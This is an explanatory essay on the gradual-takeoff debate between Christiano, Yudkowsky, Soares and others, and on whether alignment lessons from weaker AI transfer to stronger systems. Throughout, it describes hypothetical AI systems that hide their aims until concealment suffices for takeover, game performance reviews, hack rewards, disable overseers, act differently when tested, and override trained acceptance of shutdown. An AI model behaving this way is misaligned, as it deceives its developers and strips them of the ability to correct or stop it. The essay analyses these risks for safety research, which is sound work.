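# Learning to align AI on weaker systems during a gradual takeoff

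## What gradual takeoff means and why Christiano expects it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check what it does. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. How hard alignment is may depend on how the takeoff unfolds. If each AI system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, developers will spend time working with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still too weak to overpower humanity. They can iterate by building one system, finding and fixing what went wrong, and applying the lesson to the next. If capability jumps, developers may have to get alignment right on a system unlike any they have handled.

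Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and by 2021 was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His main opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague there. They think progress may jump, and they doubt that lessons from weak systems would hold for strong ones even if progress were gradual. Christiano is optimistic only compared with them. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which is the same average loss as a 10–20% chance of losing everything.

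In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution spread over decades like the Industrial Revolution, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a gradual takeoff, using some of Hanson's arguments and several new ones. The fullest exchange came in the autumn of 2021, when MIRI hosted a series of chatroom discussions among Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and researchers from other groups. MIRI later published the logs, which it describes as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". On September 14 Yudkowsky went through the 2018 essay passage by passage, typing objections as he read, and then debated Christiano live.

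In MIRI's own stark summary of that argument, Christiano held that the technology behind artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) essentially existed already in language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He expected developers to scale it up over the coming decades, with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that whoever worked it out would probably be surprised by how quickly the AGI became powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

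### The output test

Christiano wanted a definition that people could bet on, so he tied takeoff to economic output. A takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling has to finish first because otherwise any four years containing a one-year doubling would qualify. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

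World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes a period when output grows nearly seven times faster than today, and growth then speeds up again. AI Impacts, a research group, compares his test with the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would mostly count as moderate under these older definitions.

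The word has caused trouble ever since. Readers take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is far off, which is the complaint of the forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Christiano's claim runs nearly the other way. He thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the world before the most powerful kind arrives, so the upheaval starts earlier. (Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also put the large effects further from the present day.)

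Christiano is describing continuous progress, in which each system is only somewhat more capable than its predecessor. The opposite is a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend. Neither term specifies how long takeoff lasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Even if every step in such a sequence were small, a developer would have very little time on each.

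World output is also a poor measure of what AI can do. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* separates the part of the economy driven by AI from the rest, and points out that the AI part can grow steadily for years before it noticeably affects the total. In a made-up economy, AI initially accounts for 0.2% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Starting from 100, total output goes to 105, then 126, then 309. The first one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's contribution grew at the same rate throughout. Yudkowsky expects a similar pattern, and in his main scenario growth stays near 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". His additional reasons are that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the cars work, and that faster vaccine design does little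 when approval takes most of the time.

The test is therefore more useful for betting on the economy than for measuring whether one AI system resembles the next, and only that resemblance matters for learning alignment. In the discussion after the logs were published, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10–20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. He had also believed that a fast takeoff by his definition would have no historical precedent. When another commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents in estimates of prehistoric output, around the time farming spread, he conceded the point but doubted the numbers.

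### The argument from precursors

Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would change the world almost as much. He concludes that by the time anyone builds the extremely capable AI, the slightly worse one will already have been changing the world. A weaker system that comes before a dangerous one and resembles it is called a precursor system.

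Hardly anyone disputes that worse versions come first, but it is harder to show that they are only slightly worse at the things that matter. Christiano's first reason for expecting a small gap is that developers optimize for usefulness. They want systems that write, program and do research, so they measure how well the systems do these things and work on whatever falls short. An ability tends to improve gradually when people work on it from year to year, but can appear suddenly when nobody does.

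The other reason to expect a gradual takeoff is economic. When a goal is plainly valuable, many people pursue it in many ways, and in fields with heavy spending most progress is gradual on most measures. If a trivial change could make a product ten times better, some competitor would probably have made it already. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 conversations, made a statistical version of this argument. With thousands or millions of people contributing, and with useful ideas spread fairly widely, individual breakthroughs average out. A secret algorithm far better than everything before it would be a "separate, additional miracle", and it would have to appear just as AI was starting to speed up AI research.

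Christiano applies the same reasoning to a change of method. If another method replaces deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which current AI is based on), he expects it to start out worse and to attract serious investment well before it overtakes deep learning. The performance of both methods would change continuously, and observers would have plenty of data before the new one moved ahead.

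Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Yudkowsky's oldest argument for a sudden takeoff is that an AI able to design better AI would set off a runaway process. Christiano accepts that there will be runaway growth, but he argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and will already have sped up progress.

If all this is right, earlier systems could nearly do whatever a dangerous system can do. The historical record gives this argument reasonable support. AI Impacts concludes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that large technological discontinuities appear to be rare. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception and says he would be persuaded to expect a jump in AI if the case for it were anywhere near as strong as the case for a jump in bombs.

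The exceptions within AI are more instructive because they show how much progress depends on investment. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano found that Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and that AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, his best guess was that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He did not deny that this was a large jump, but he argued that it happened because almost nobody had been investing in better Go programs before DeepMind.

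The two had a similar exchange in November 2021 about EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors needed. Yudkowsky at first thought it might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano replied that a roughly fourfold gain in a year was unremarkable on a benchmark that few people were working on and that had already been improving quickly. Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming from a busy, well-funded field rather than a neglected one, and Christiano agreed that "something like that is definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected the relevant field to have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. He said that big applications arising from clever insights in uncrowded areas would count seriously against his view.

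A commenter on the logs pointed out a weakness in this argument, which is that how crowded a field looks depends on how it is defined. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a defender of gradual progress can define the field narrowly enough that it looks empty. Christiano answered that there is less room for surprise as the stakes rise. A small group can startle the world with a game-playing program, but will find it much harder to outdo a field that is absorbing a visible share of the world's investment. That seems right, but it only makes a jump less likely, and by his own numbers the chance of a fast takeoff is still nearly one in three.

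### Chimpanzees, the Wright Flyer and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky agrees that precursors will exist but denies that their impact must be proportional to how much of the later system's design they share. An earlier system may contain nineteen of the twenty critical insights behind a later one and still not have 95% of its ability, let alone 95% of its impact. For example, no cryptocurrency developed a year before Bitcoin used most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

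His central example is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have nearly all the machinery that human brains have, but chimpanzees have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. According to Alexander, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second produced a species that took over the planet. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI, counted from the Dartmouth conference of the mid-1950s, is about one year. Alexander calls this a very forced comparison, and it is, but a year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would fail Christiano's test.

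Christiano has called human evolution the best argument against his view. His reply is that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and hardly at all for doing science or accumulating culture. Small changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore have been available for a very long time without being selected. Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales shoot up from almost nothing, but the jump mostly reflects how odd the company was before. AI developers care about usefulness directly, so they should make such gains as they go.

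Yudkowsky concedes that if people optimize for generality, the curve should look at least somewhat different. But he thinks evolution shows that a small change to some designs can bring in many abilities together, since a modest change to a brain shaped for chimpanzee problems yielded one that could handle nuclear physics. AI developers might stumble on such a design before they reach useful half-general systems. Alexander came away persuaded that the analogy should carry little weight either way, which seems fair. Christiano's reply removes the main reason to expect AI to repeat the human jump, but it gives no positive reason to expect smoothness. For that, he has to return to the record of other technologies.

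Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer were gliders, which could carry a pilot but had no engine, rather than powered aircraft that flew 80% slower. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in several of the 2021 conversations, answered on Christiano's behalf that the first powered flight barely affected travel. Large numbers of people cared about something like cost per mile, and aircraft needed years of investment before they changed it. On this view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, with a similarly modest effect. Both of them have the history right, but they disagree about whether the first true AGI would be as feeble as the first aeroplane, which the history of aviation can't settle.

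A nuclear pile shows how a smooth input can produce a sudden output without any jump in the underlying technology. The neutron multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. At a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations, while at 1.001, only 0.2 percent higher, they grow to about 22 billion. Yudkowsky remarks that an almost critical pile of course existed an hour before the first critical one in Chicago. An AI might cross a similar threshold if each improvement it made to itself led, on average, to more than one further improvement.

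The example also partly supports Christiano's view, because a pile just below the threshold already amplifies neutrons. If its multiplication factor is k, it multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k): tenfold at 0.9, a hundredfold at 0.99 and a thousandfold at 0.999. Physicists who track k can therefore tell that the threshold is close. Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvement is likewise that the feedback should be visible before it sustains itself. But continuity alone doesn't determine how long the warning lasts, which could be years or an hour depending on how fast someone is stacking the pile.

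### From smooth capability to learned alignment

Even if Christiano is right about all of this and every system has a close precursor, that would not be enough for developers to count on learning alignment along the way. He has been careful to distinguish his forecast about AI performance from claims about risk. In the same discussion of the logs, he wrote that he was predicting relatively continuous and predictable growth in the performance of AI systems, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually". He had told Yudkowsky much the same in September, saying that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff makes it more valuable to prepare in advance.

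One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how a small increase in an AI's ability to conceal can reverse its behaviour. In the example, an AI wants something its operators would forbid, and it can hide 95% of what its actions mean. It expects to be caught, so it behaves well, and the operators conclude that it has learned what they dislike. A later version can hide everything, so it does what they would forbid. The operators had studied a weaker version, but they drew the wrong lesson from it. To rule such cases out, a gradualist has to show transfer, meaning that an alignment method or lesson that holds at one level of capability still holds at a higher one. A curve of rising performance cannot show this.

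## How weaker systems could teach developers to align stronger ones

Christiano argues for transfer, but little of his argument appears in the 2021 logs because he and Yudkowsky spent most of that debate on the speed of progress. He states his claims about alignment most plainly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a June 2022 post replying to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Christiano warns there that he gives most of his disagreements without argument. He explains much of the reasoning behind them in interviews and debates from the same period.

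### One critical try, many earlier ones

The first critical try is the first time a system is capable enough that nobody could undo an alignment failure. Yudkowsky and Christiano both think alignment has to work on that try. But Christiano objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to a much stronger claim, that developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He agrees that a scientific problem like that would be incredibly hard, but he doesn't think alignment is one. He expects ordinary research, with plenty of trial and error, to teach developers a lot.

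The first Moon landing shows that people can learn from earlier tests even when they have only one critical try. Nobody could rehearse the whole landing, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the same kind of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The engineers also knew which part of the descent remained untested, and AI developers may not have that advantage. Christiano concedes that developers won't be able to tell clearly from experience which early experiments resemble the later danger, and that nothing will force them to solve alignment before they build AGI. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, but has a smaller effect on the scientific problem.

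### What developers can study early

In 2022, researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they couldn't answer, and standards for interpretability (the study of what a neural network computes internally) that they couldn't meet. An unmet standard is useful because people can measure how far they fall short. If a plan for aligning powerful AI depends on understanding a model's internals to a certain level, developers can try to reach that level on a model too weak to do serious harm. If they fail, they learn early that the plan needs work.

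Christiano is most confident about reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. In a discussion in December 2022, he said that researchers could almost certainly study it in the laboratory and measure how well their remedies worked. In one experiment he described, an overseer corrects the AI whenever it cheats, but a sufficiently capable AI could disable the overseer. Researchers would compare AIs of increasing ability and look for one that behaves well, with no failed attempts at cheating, until it can disable the overseer. This would reproduce the reversal in Yudkowsky's concealment example without doing damage.

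A laboratory result still has to hold for stronger systems. Christiano advises researchers to look for methods that have no particular reason to break at the same time as failures become catastrophic. For example, a method that works only while the AI cannot fool its overseers would not qualify. The advice is sensible, but researchers may not find such a method.

Christiano also doubts that misaligned systems would all hide their misalignment. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, he suggested that while some might wait for a larger gain, others would settle for a smaller one, such as an island in the Caribbean or an undeserved good review. Developers would then have real failures to examine. He has since pointed out a limit on what they can learn from tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture in which Christiano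 said that AI systems can notice that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

Developers can draw the wrong lesson even from failures they can see, as another of Christiano's examples from 2021 shows. An AI cares only about getting good performance reviews. Its developers review it weekly, and one week it earns a high score by fooling them. They find out the following week, so they change the training to penalize anything that looks bad within a month. This works, and so does every later extension of the review period, but the AI still cares only about its reviews. The developers have never seen what it would do if it could deceive them for longer than their longest review period, or take control of the reviews permanently.

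Christiano told Filan that it is hard to see which remedies are "band-aids" and which address the underlying problem. More iteration alone won't fix this weakness in the optimistic case, since the developers in the example iterated diligently and every result was encouraging.

### Training without a leap

Yudkowsky worries about developers who train an AI on safe, easy tasks and then rely on it at a far higher level of intelligence. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, because developers keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases and can correct its behaviour at each level before it reaches the next. Similarly, he thinks early transformative systems will probably train on small tasks with quick feedback, then carry out very large projects by combining those skills in big collaborations that at first involve many people.

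The overseers have to improve as well. Christiano is most hopeful about training in which the reward, meaning the score the AI learns to maximize, "gets smarter in parallel with the agent". In a simple version, one AI proposes plans while another helps people judge them. Both learn from the same data, so whatever improves the planner should also improve the assistant that helps judge its plans. If the judging stays good enough, any action the planner knows people would reject earns a low score.

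This answers the objection about one enormous leap, but one of the small steps will still make a system able to overpower its developers, and they can't use training to correct a failure that leaves them unable to train it. Christiano thinks there is probably no reward that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI pursue as hard as possible. His scheme therefore depends on the judges never falling far behind the systems they evaluate.

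### Who does the work

In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* how gradual progress would change the field. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, so people already worried about catastrophe do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in commercial systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and industry puts a lot of work into solving them.

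Shlegeris concluded that early researchers should look for the problems that industry won't handle by default. He had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several of Christiano's proposals anyway. For instance, a company that already relies on AI to answer questions will use it to help evaluate the next model. He was much less sure whether companies would push such methods to their limits.

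Commercial pressure helps only with failures that make a product worse. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, because a system that cares only about good reviews can still do a lot of useful work. Customers may therefore be satisfied long before the system is safe to trust with power. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions, because ordinary feedback will arrive too late.

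### Using AI to align the next AI

Bootstrapping means using AI systems that are already aligned well enough to help align stronger ones. Christiano expects AI to become useful for this before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. At first it might help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, pointing out problems with them and proposing changes. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research in general, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

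People would still have to judge the results. Christiano argues that in almost every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. This is convincing when researchers can run a test, such as trying out a method that an AI claims will make a model misbehave. A proposal for aligning a much more capable system is harder to check because that system doesn't exist yet. Christiano's performance-review example also shows how a remedy can pass every available test and still fail.

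In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that early AIs only need to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, after which each generation improves the next. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how hard it is to start. It recommends handing the work over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no smarter than top human experts, because smarter ones would be harder to align. Such AIs might already run more than thirty times as fast as people.

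Redwood gives the AIs perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they get a good start and have about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival projects. But this estimate mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI secretly works against them, and Redwood considers scheming a large part of the difficulty. It also says people can't effectively check an AI's work on the most open-ended parts of the task, which directly challenges Christiano's point about checking.

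Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much work AI might do for a cautious developer that had a lead over its competitors and used it to pause and work on alignment. In his example, the computers that trained a model can run enough copies of it to produce about 20 million tokens (fragments of text) per second. If 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's time, that equals 200,000 researchers working around the clock. Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. He also warns that human supervisors could limit how fast the work goes, that a thief could erase the lead by stealing the model, and that nobody knows whether the helpful abilities will arrive before the dangerous ones.

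### Whether alignment research can keep up

In the 2021 debate, Christiano spoke of AI research accelerating through doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes half as long as the one before. The doublings would then take at most 24 months in total (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), however many there are. Real progress would run into limits such as the supply of chips. Suppose also that finding and fixing an alignment problem initially takes three months. The table shows how many fixes fit into each doubling under different assumptions about how alignment work speeds up.

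| Doubling | Length in months | Fixes always take 3 months | Fix time falls by a third per doubling | Fix time halves per doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 4 |

If fixes always take three months, developers complete seven of them in the first three doublings. All the remaining doublings occur in the final three months, while developers work on the eighth. Progress is continuous throughout, but developers lose the chance to respond to it. Faster alignment work helps, but it has to keep pace with the doublings. If the time per fix falls by only a third with each doubling, the sixth doubling is too short for developers to complete one fix.

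Christiano's argument therefore depends on alignment research accelerating about as much as the rest of AI research. This may happen, since the same AI workers can do both kinds of research, and Redwood expects alignment to benefit more from extra thinking and depend less on extra computing power than other AI research. But some delays are harder to shorten. If it takes a month to find out whether an AI has deceived its developers, faster researchers would still have to wait that month.

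### How much risk Christiano sees

Christiano has never assumed that developers would learn alignment simply by building AI. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits Christiano's 2016 essay of the same name, which rejected the attitude that "we'll know how to cross that bridge when we come to it". In 2022 he wrote that no current plan was especially likely to work without a lot of iteration, and that it would be better to start with one that at least looked sound on paper. He also expected that once AI had a large impact, the world would become unrecognizable in years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months.

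His published estimates reflect these doubts. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts figures he gave in 2023, when he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He attributed 15 percentage points of this to systems that humans build and 7 to smarter systems that those AIs build. He described the numbers as best guesses that could change from day to day.

In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year and a 15% risk within three years. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 22%, which had no deadline. He also wrote that AI able to fully automate AI research might produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in nearly a decade, and that such rapid progress would make alignment harder.

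Two months later, Christiano said in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%, and much higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. This makes bootstrapping much more than a supplement to human research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go as fast as they can, and wants them to pause algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

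## Why the lessons may not carry over to stronger systems

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Christiano's account of smooth progress and still expect developers to fail, because lessons from weak systems may not transfer to stronger ones. They and the alignment researcher John Wentworth have given several reasons to think these lessons often won't transfer.

### Good behaviour that ends when it stops paying

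In his September 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky's example of concealment was about an AI's incentives, which can change suddenly even while its skill at hiding improves smoothly. He saw a discontinuity between an AI that expects 95% concealment, one that is moderately sure of complete concealment, and one that is very certain of it. The weaker AI might come only two hours before the stronger one.

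As a made-up example, suppose a takeover plan has twenty steps and fails if the operators notice any of them. An AI with a 95% chance of hiding each step succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. If the AI only tries the plan when its chance of success is at least 90%, it behaves perfectly at the first two levels and attempts the takeover at the third.

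Yudkowsky also described an earlier stage, in which an AI only partly understands its situation and avoids a few things its operators would object to. He expected most operators to be pleased with this behavior. More careful ones might recognize it as a warning and stop, but he thought they still wouldn't know how to align the AI, and somebody else would go ahead.

Christiano answered a later version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects researchers to study such deception in advance. He also doesn't think it matters much that deception would hide other problems, because developers would die anyway if they failed to solve deception, and could study the hidden problems once they solved it.

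This makes deception the problem to solve first, but developers would also need to know when they had solved it. If they stop finding deception, the AI may have stopped deceiving them, or it may have become better at it.

Christiano also doubts that AIs could conceal their abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, he expects earlier ones to have done something only slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect warning of what AIs can do, but a weaker reason to expect warning of what they want, since an AI can do excellent work while it waits for a chance to pursue other goals.

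### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gave a reason for failure that doesn't require the AI to be plotting beforehand. He expects some AI to eventually generalize far beyond its training and master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. He expects that its alignment will not generalize along with these abilities, and calls this the sharp left turn.

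Soares's argument starts from the claim that an AI's false beliefs get corrected in a way that its wrong goals don't. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, and plans based on them fail in any field. Very different kinds of training therefore push AIs toward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, which Soares compares to a well that an AI slides into from many starting points. But these ways of thinking serve almost any goal, and having the wrong goal doesn't make an AI worse at predicting the world. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere.

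Soares thinks a rapid gain in capability also damages whatever alignment the AI already had. Staying in operation helps with nearly any goal, so a more capable AI has a reason to override a trained habit of letting people shut it down.

He illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains AIs in video games to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The AIs also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one AI takes the turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown stops working.

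Human evolution is the main example here, as evidence about goals rather than about jumps in ability. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because these worked well at the time. When humans became able to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but kept enjoying good food and invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

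Soares expects AIs to do better on many measures of alignment before the turn, so he doesn't count their good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He admits that this is inconvenient. People who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he couldn't specify the thresholds in advance. This makes his claim hard to test on weak systems, which weakens his argument and is also a problem for developers.

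In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and two other alignment researchers at DeepMind (2022) split the idea into claims that people could dispute separately. The table lists these claims, with an assessment of whether each needs a sudden jump in capability.

| Claim | Does it need a sudden jump? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize to many new domains | No |
| They generalize in all these domains at the same time (optional) | No, they could rise together gradually |
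| They generalize in an abrupt transition (optional) | Yes, by definition |
| Alignment methods that used to work now fail | No, but the AI must work differently or reach a qualitatively higher level |
| People don't notice in time to intervene | Usually, though inattention could have the same effect |
| People notice but can't fix alignment in time | No, alignment work only has to be too slow |

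A gradual takeoff therefore rules out one optional claim and makes one of the two routes to failure less likely, but the core of the argument still holds. Gradual progress can also lead to an abrupt change. An AI's skills may improve steadily while one missing ability limits what it can do with them. If it then comes to understand that it is an AI in training, or builds up enough memory, the skills it already has could become much more effective.

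The fourth claim in the table matters most for iteration. Krakovna and colleagues proposed mechanisms for the spread of capabilities and for abrupt transitions, but left explaining why alignment methods would fail to a later post.

Christiano replied that developers can keep correcting an AI as its intelligence rises. In a follow-up essay, Soares objected that this assumes the AI's new abilities all come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. If an AI also gains abilities by reasoning and accumulating knowledge, adjusting its training may come too late to correct the effects. Developers' tools for reading its thoughts could also fail. Soares imagines scientists who scan animal brains throughout evolution and learn to decode vision very well, then find that the same tools can't interpret abstract mathematical thought.

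### Breeders and a demigod

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers a comparison with animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he thinks those humans would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond present human ability.

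This is a better comparison in one important respect, because breeders can see a bad trait and select against it, but they still select on behaviour they can observe. Dogs don't know they are being bred, whereas a subject as clever as its breeders could learn what they reward and act accordingly. Christiano's version relies on friendly subjects taking over as breeders before that becomes a serious problem. It is a reason to be much more tentative than Yudkowsky, as Christiano says, but he doesn't present it as proof that alignment will hold.

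Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also rejects evolution as a close model of AI training. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to pass on their genes, so she gives them innate drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests her design in Pleistocene Africa, where it works. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have the same drives, but Ev never tested them in the world people have since built.

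Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace deny that this counts as a failure, pointing out that humans haven't died out and that most still want children. Byrnes replies that if people really cared about spreading their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. He doesn't think the story can settle whether Ev should be pleased, since nobody has specified exactly what she wanted. But the outcome did surprise her, which is the relevant point for AI developers.

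Byrnes attributes the surprise to humans' combined ability to produce new ideas, judge which ones make sense and keep building on those. An AI with all three abilities could repeatedly create situations for which its developers had never trained it. Byrnes calls this a sharp left turn, and he expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. In early 2025 he judged that no public model had the full combination to any significant degree, so their good behaviour was not a test of what would happen after the transition.

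Byrnes also presents the opposite case, drawn mainly from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. They argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because people usually know whether they want something long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that learned human preferences could apply them to things nobody can yet do, and could ask when it was unsure.

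Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people take part at every step, they can give their opinion of each new option as it appears. An AI that works alone for a long time needs motives that survive repeated changes in how it understands the world. Developers can watch their AIs far more closely than Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, could watch. Byrnes still leans toward pessimism, mainly because he expects people to build AIs that work independently.

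That seems the most useful way to divide the question. It implies that lessons from a closely supervised AI transfer better to a stronger AI under similar supervision than to an equally strong one working without it. But the speed and complexity of an AI's work may make close supervision hard to maintain.

### Problems that nobody notices

Wentworth's objection applies even if AIs never hide anything. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a single-hose portable air conditioner that customers rated 4.7 out of 5. The hose blows hot air out of the window, and warm outside air leaks in through gaps all over the house to replace it. Customers feel the cool air in front of the machine and are satisfied. Of 104 reviews, only four gave it one star, and none mentioned the leak.

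Wentworth claims that people fix major problems only when the problems are obvious. Waiting doesn't make them obvious, and a regulator who can't see a problem won't fix it either. Alignment is especially prone to hidden problems because developers often train AIs on human judgements of what is good. When people mistake something bad for something good, training rewards the AI for it. A much more capable AI could pursue the appearance of success until it produced what Wentworth calls a "Potemkin village world", where things only look good.

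The air conditioner example is less clear-cut than it first seemed. Christiano estimated that a single-hose unit is about 25–30% less efficient than a two-hose one. He thought buyers overestimated its value by only about 10%, because they mostly want to cool the room they are in. Wentworth then examined the official US efficiency rating, which accounts for the outdoor air that leaks in. But 80% of the rating's weight is on a test in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the room, so the leak barely affects the rating. Experts had noticed the problem, but their rating still hid much of it from buyers.

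One reader answered that problems vary in how hard they are to find, so researchers might miss one during weeks of testing and find it after months or years. Wentworth accepted this and built it into a simple model in which a group of researchers can find 80% of all problems. They find half of those in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. They never find the remaining 20% because they don't know what to ask. They have found 70% of all problems after seven weeks and just over 79% after about two and a half years.

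The model partly supports both sides. Suppose there are five fatal problems and the researchers' chances of finding each are independent. Their chance of finding all five is about 17% with seven weeks and about 32% with two and a half years. The extra time nearly doubles their chance of survival, but they still probably die, and no further delay raises that chance above 33%.

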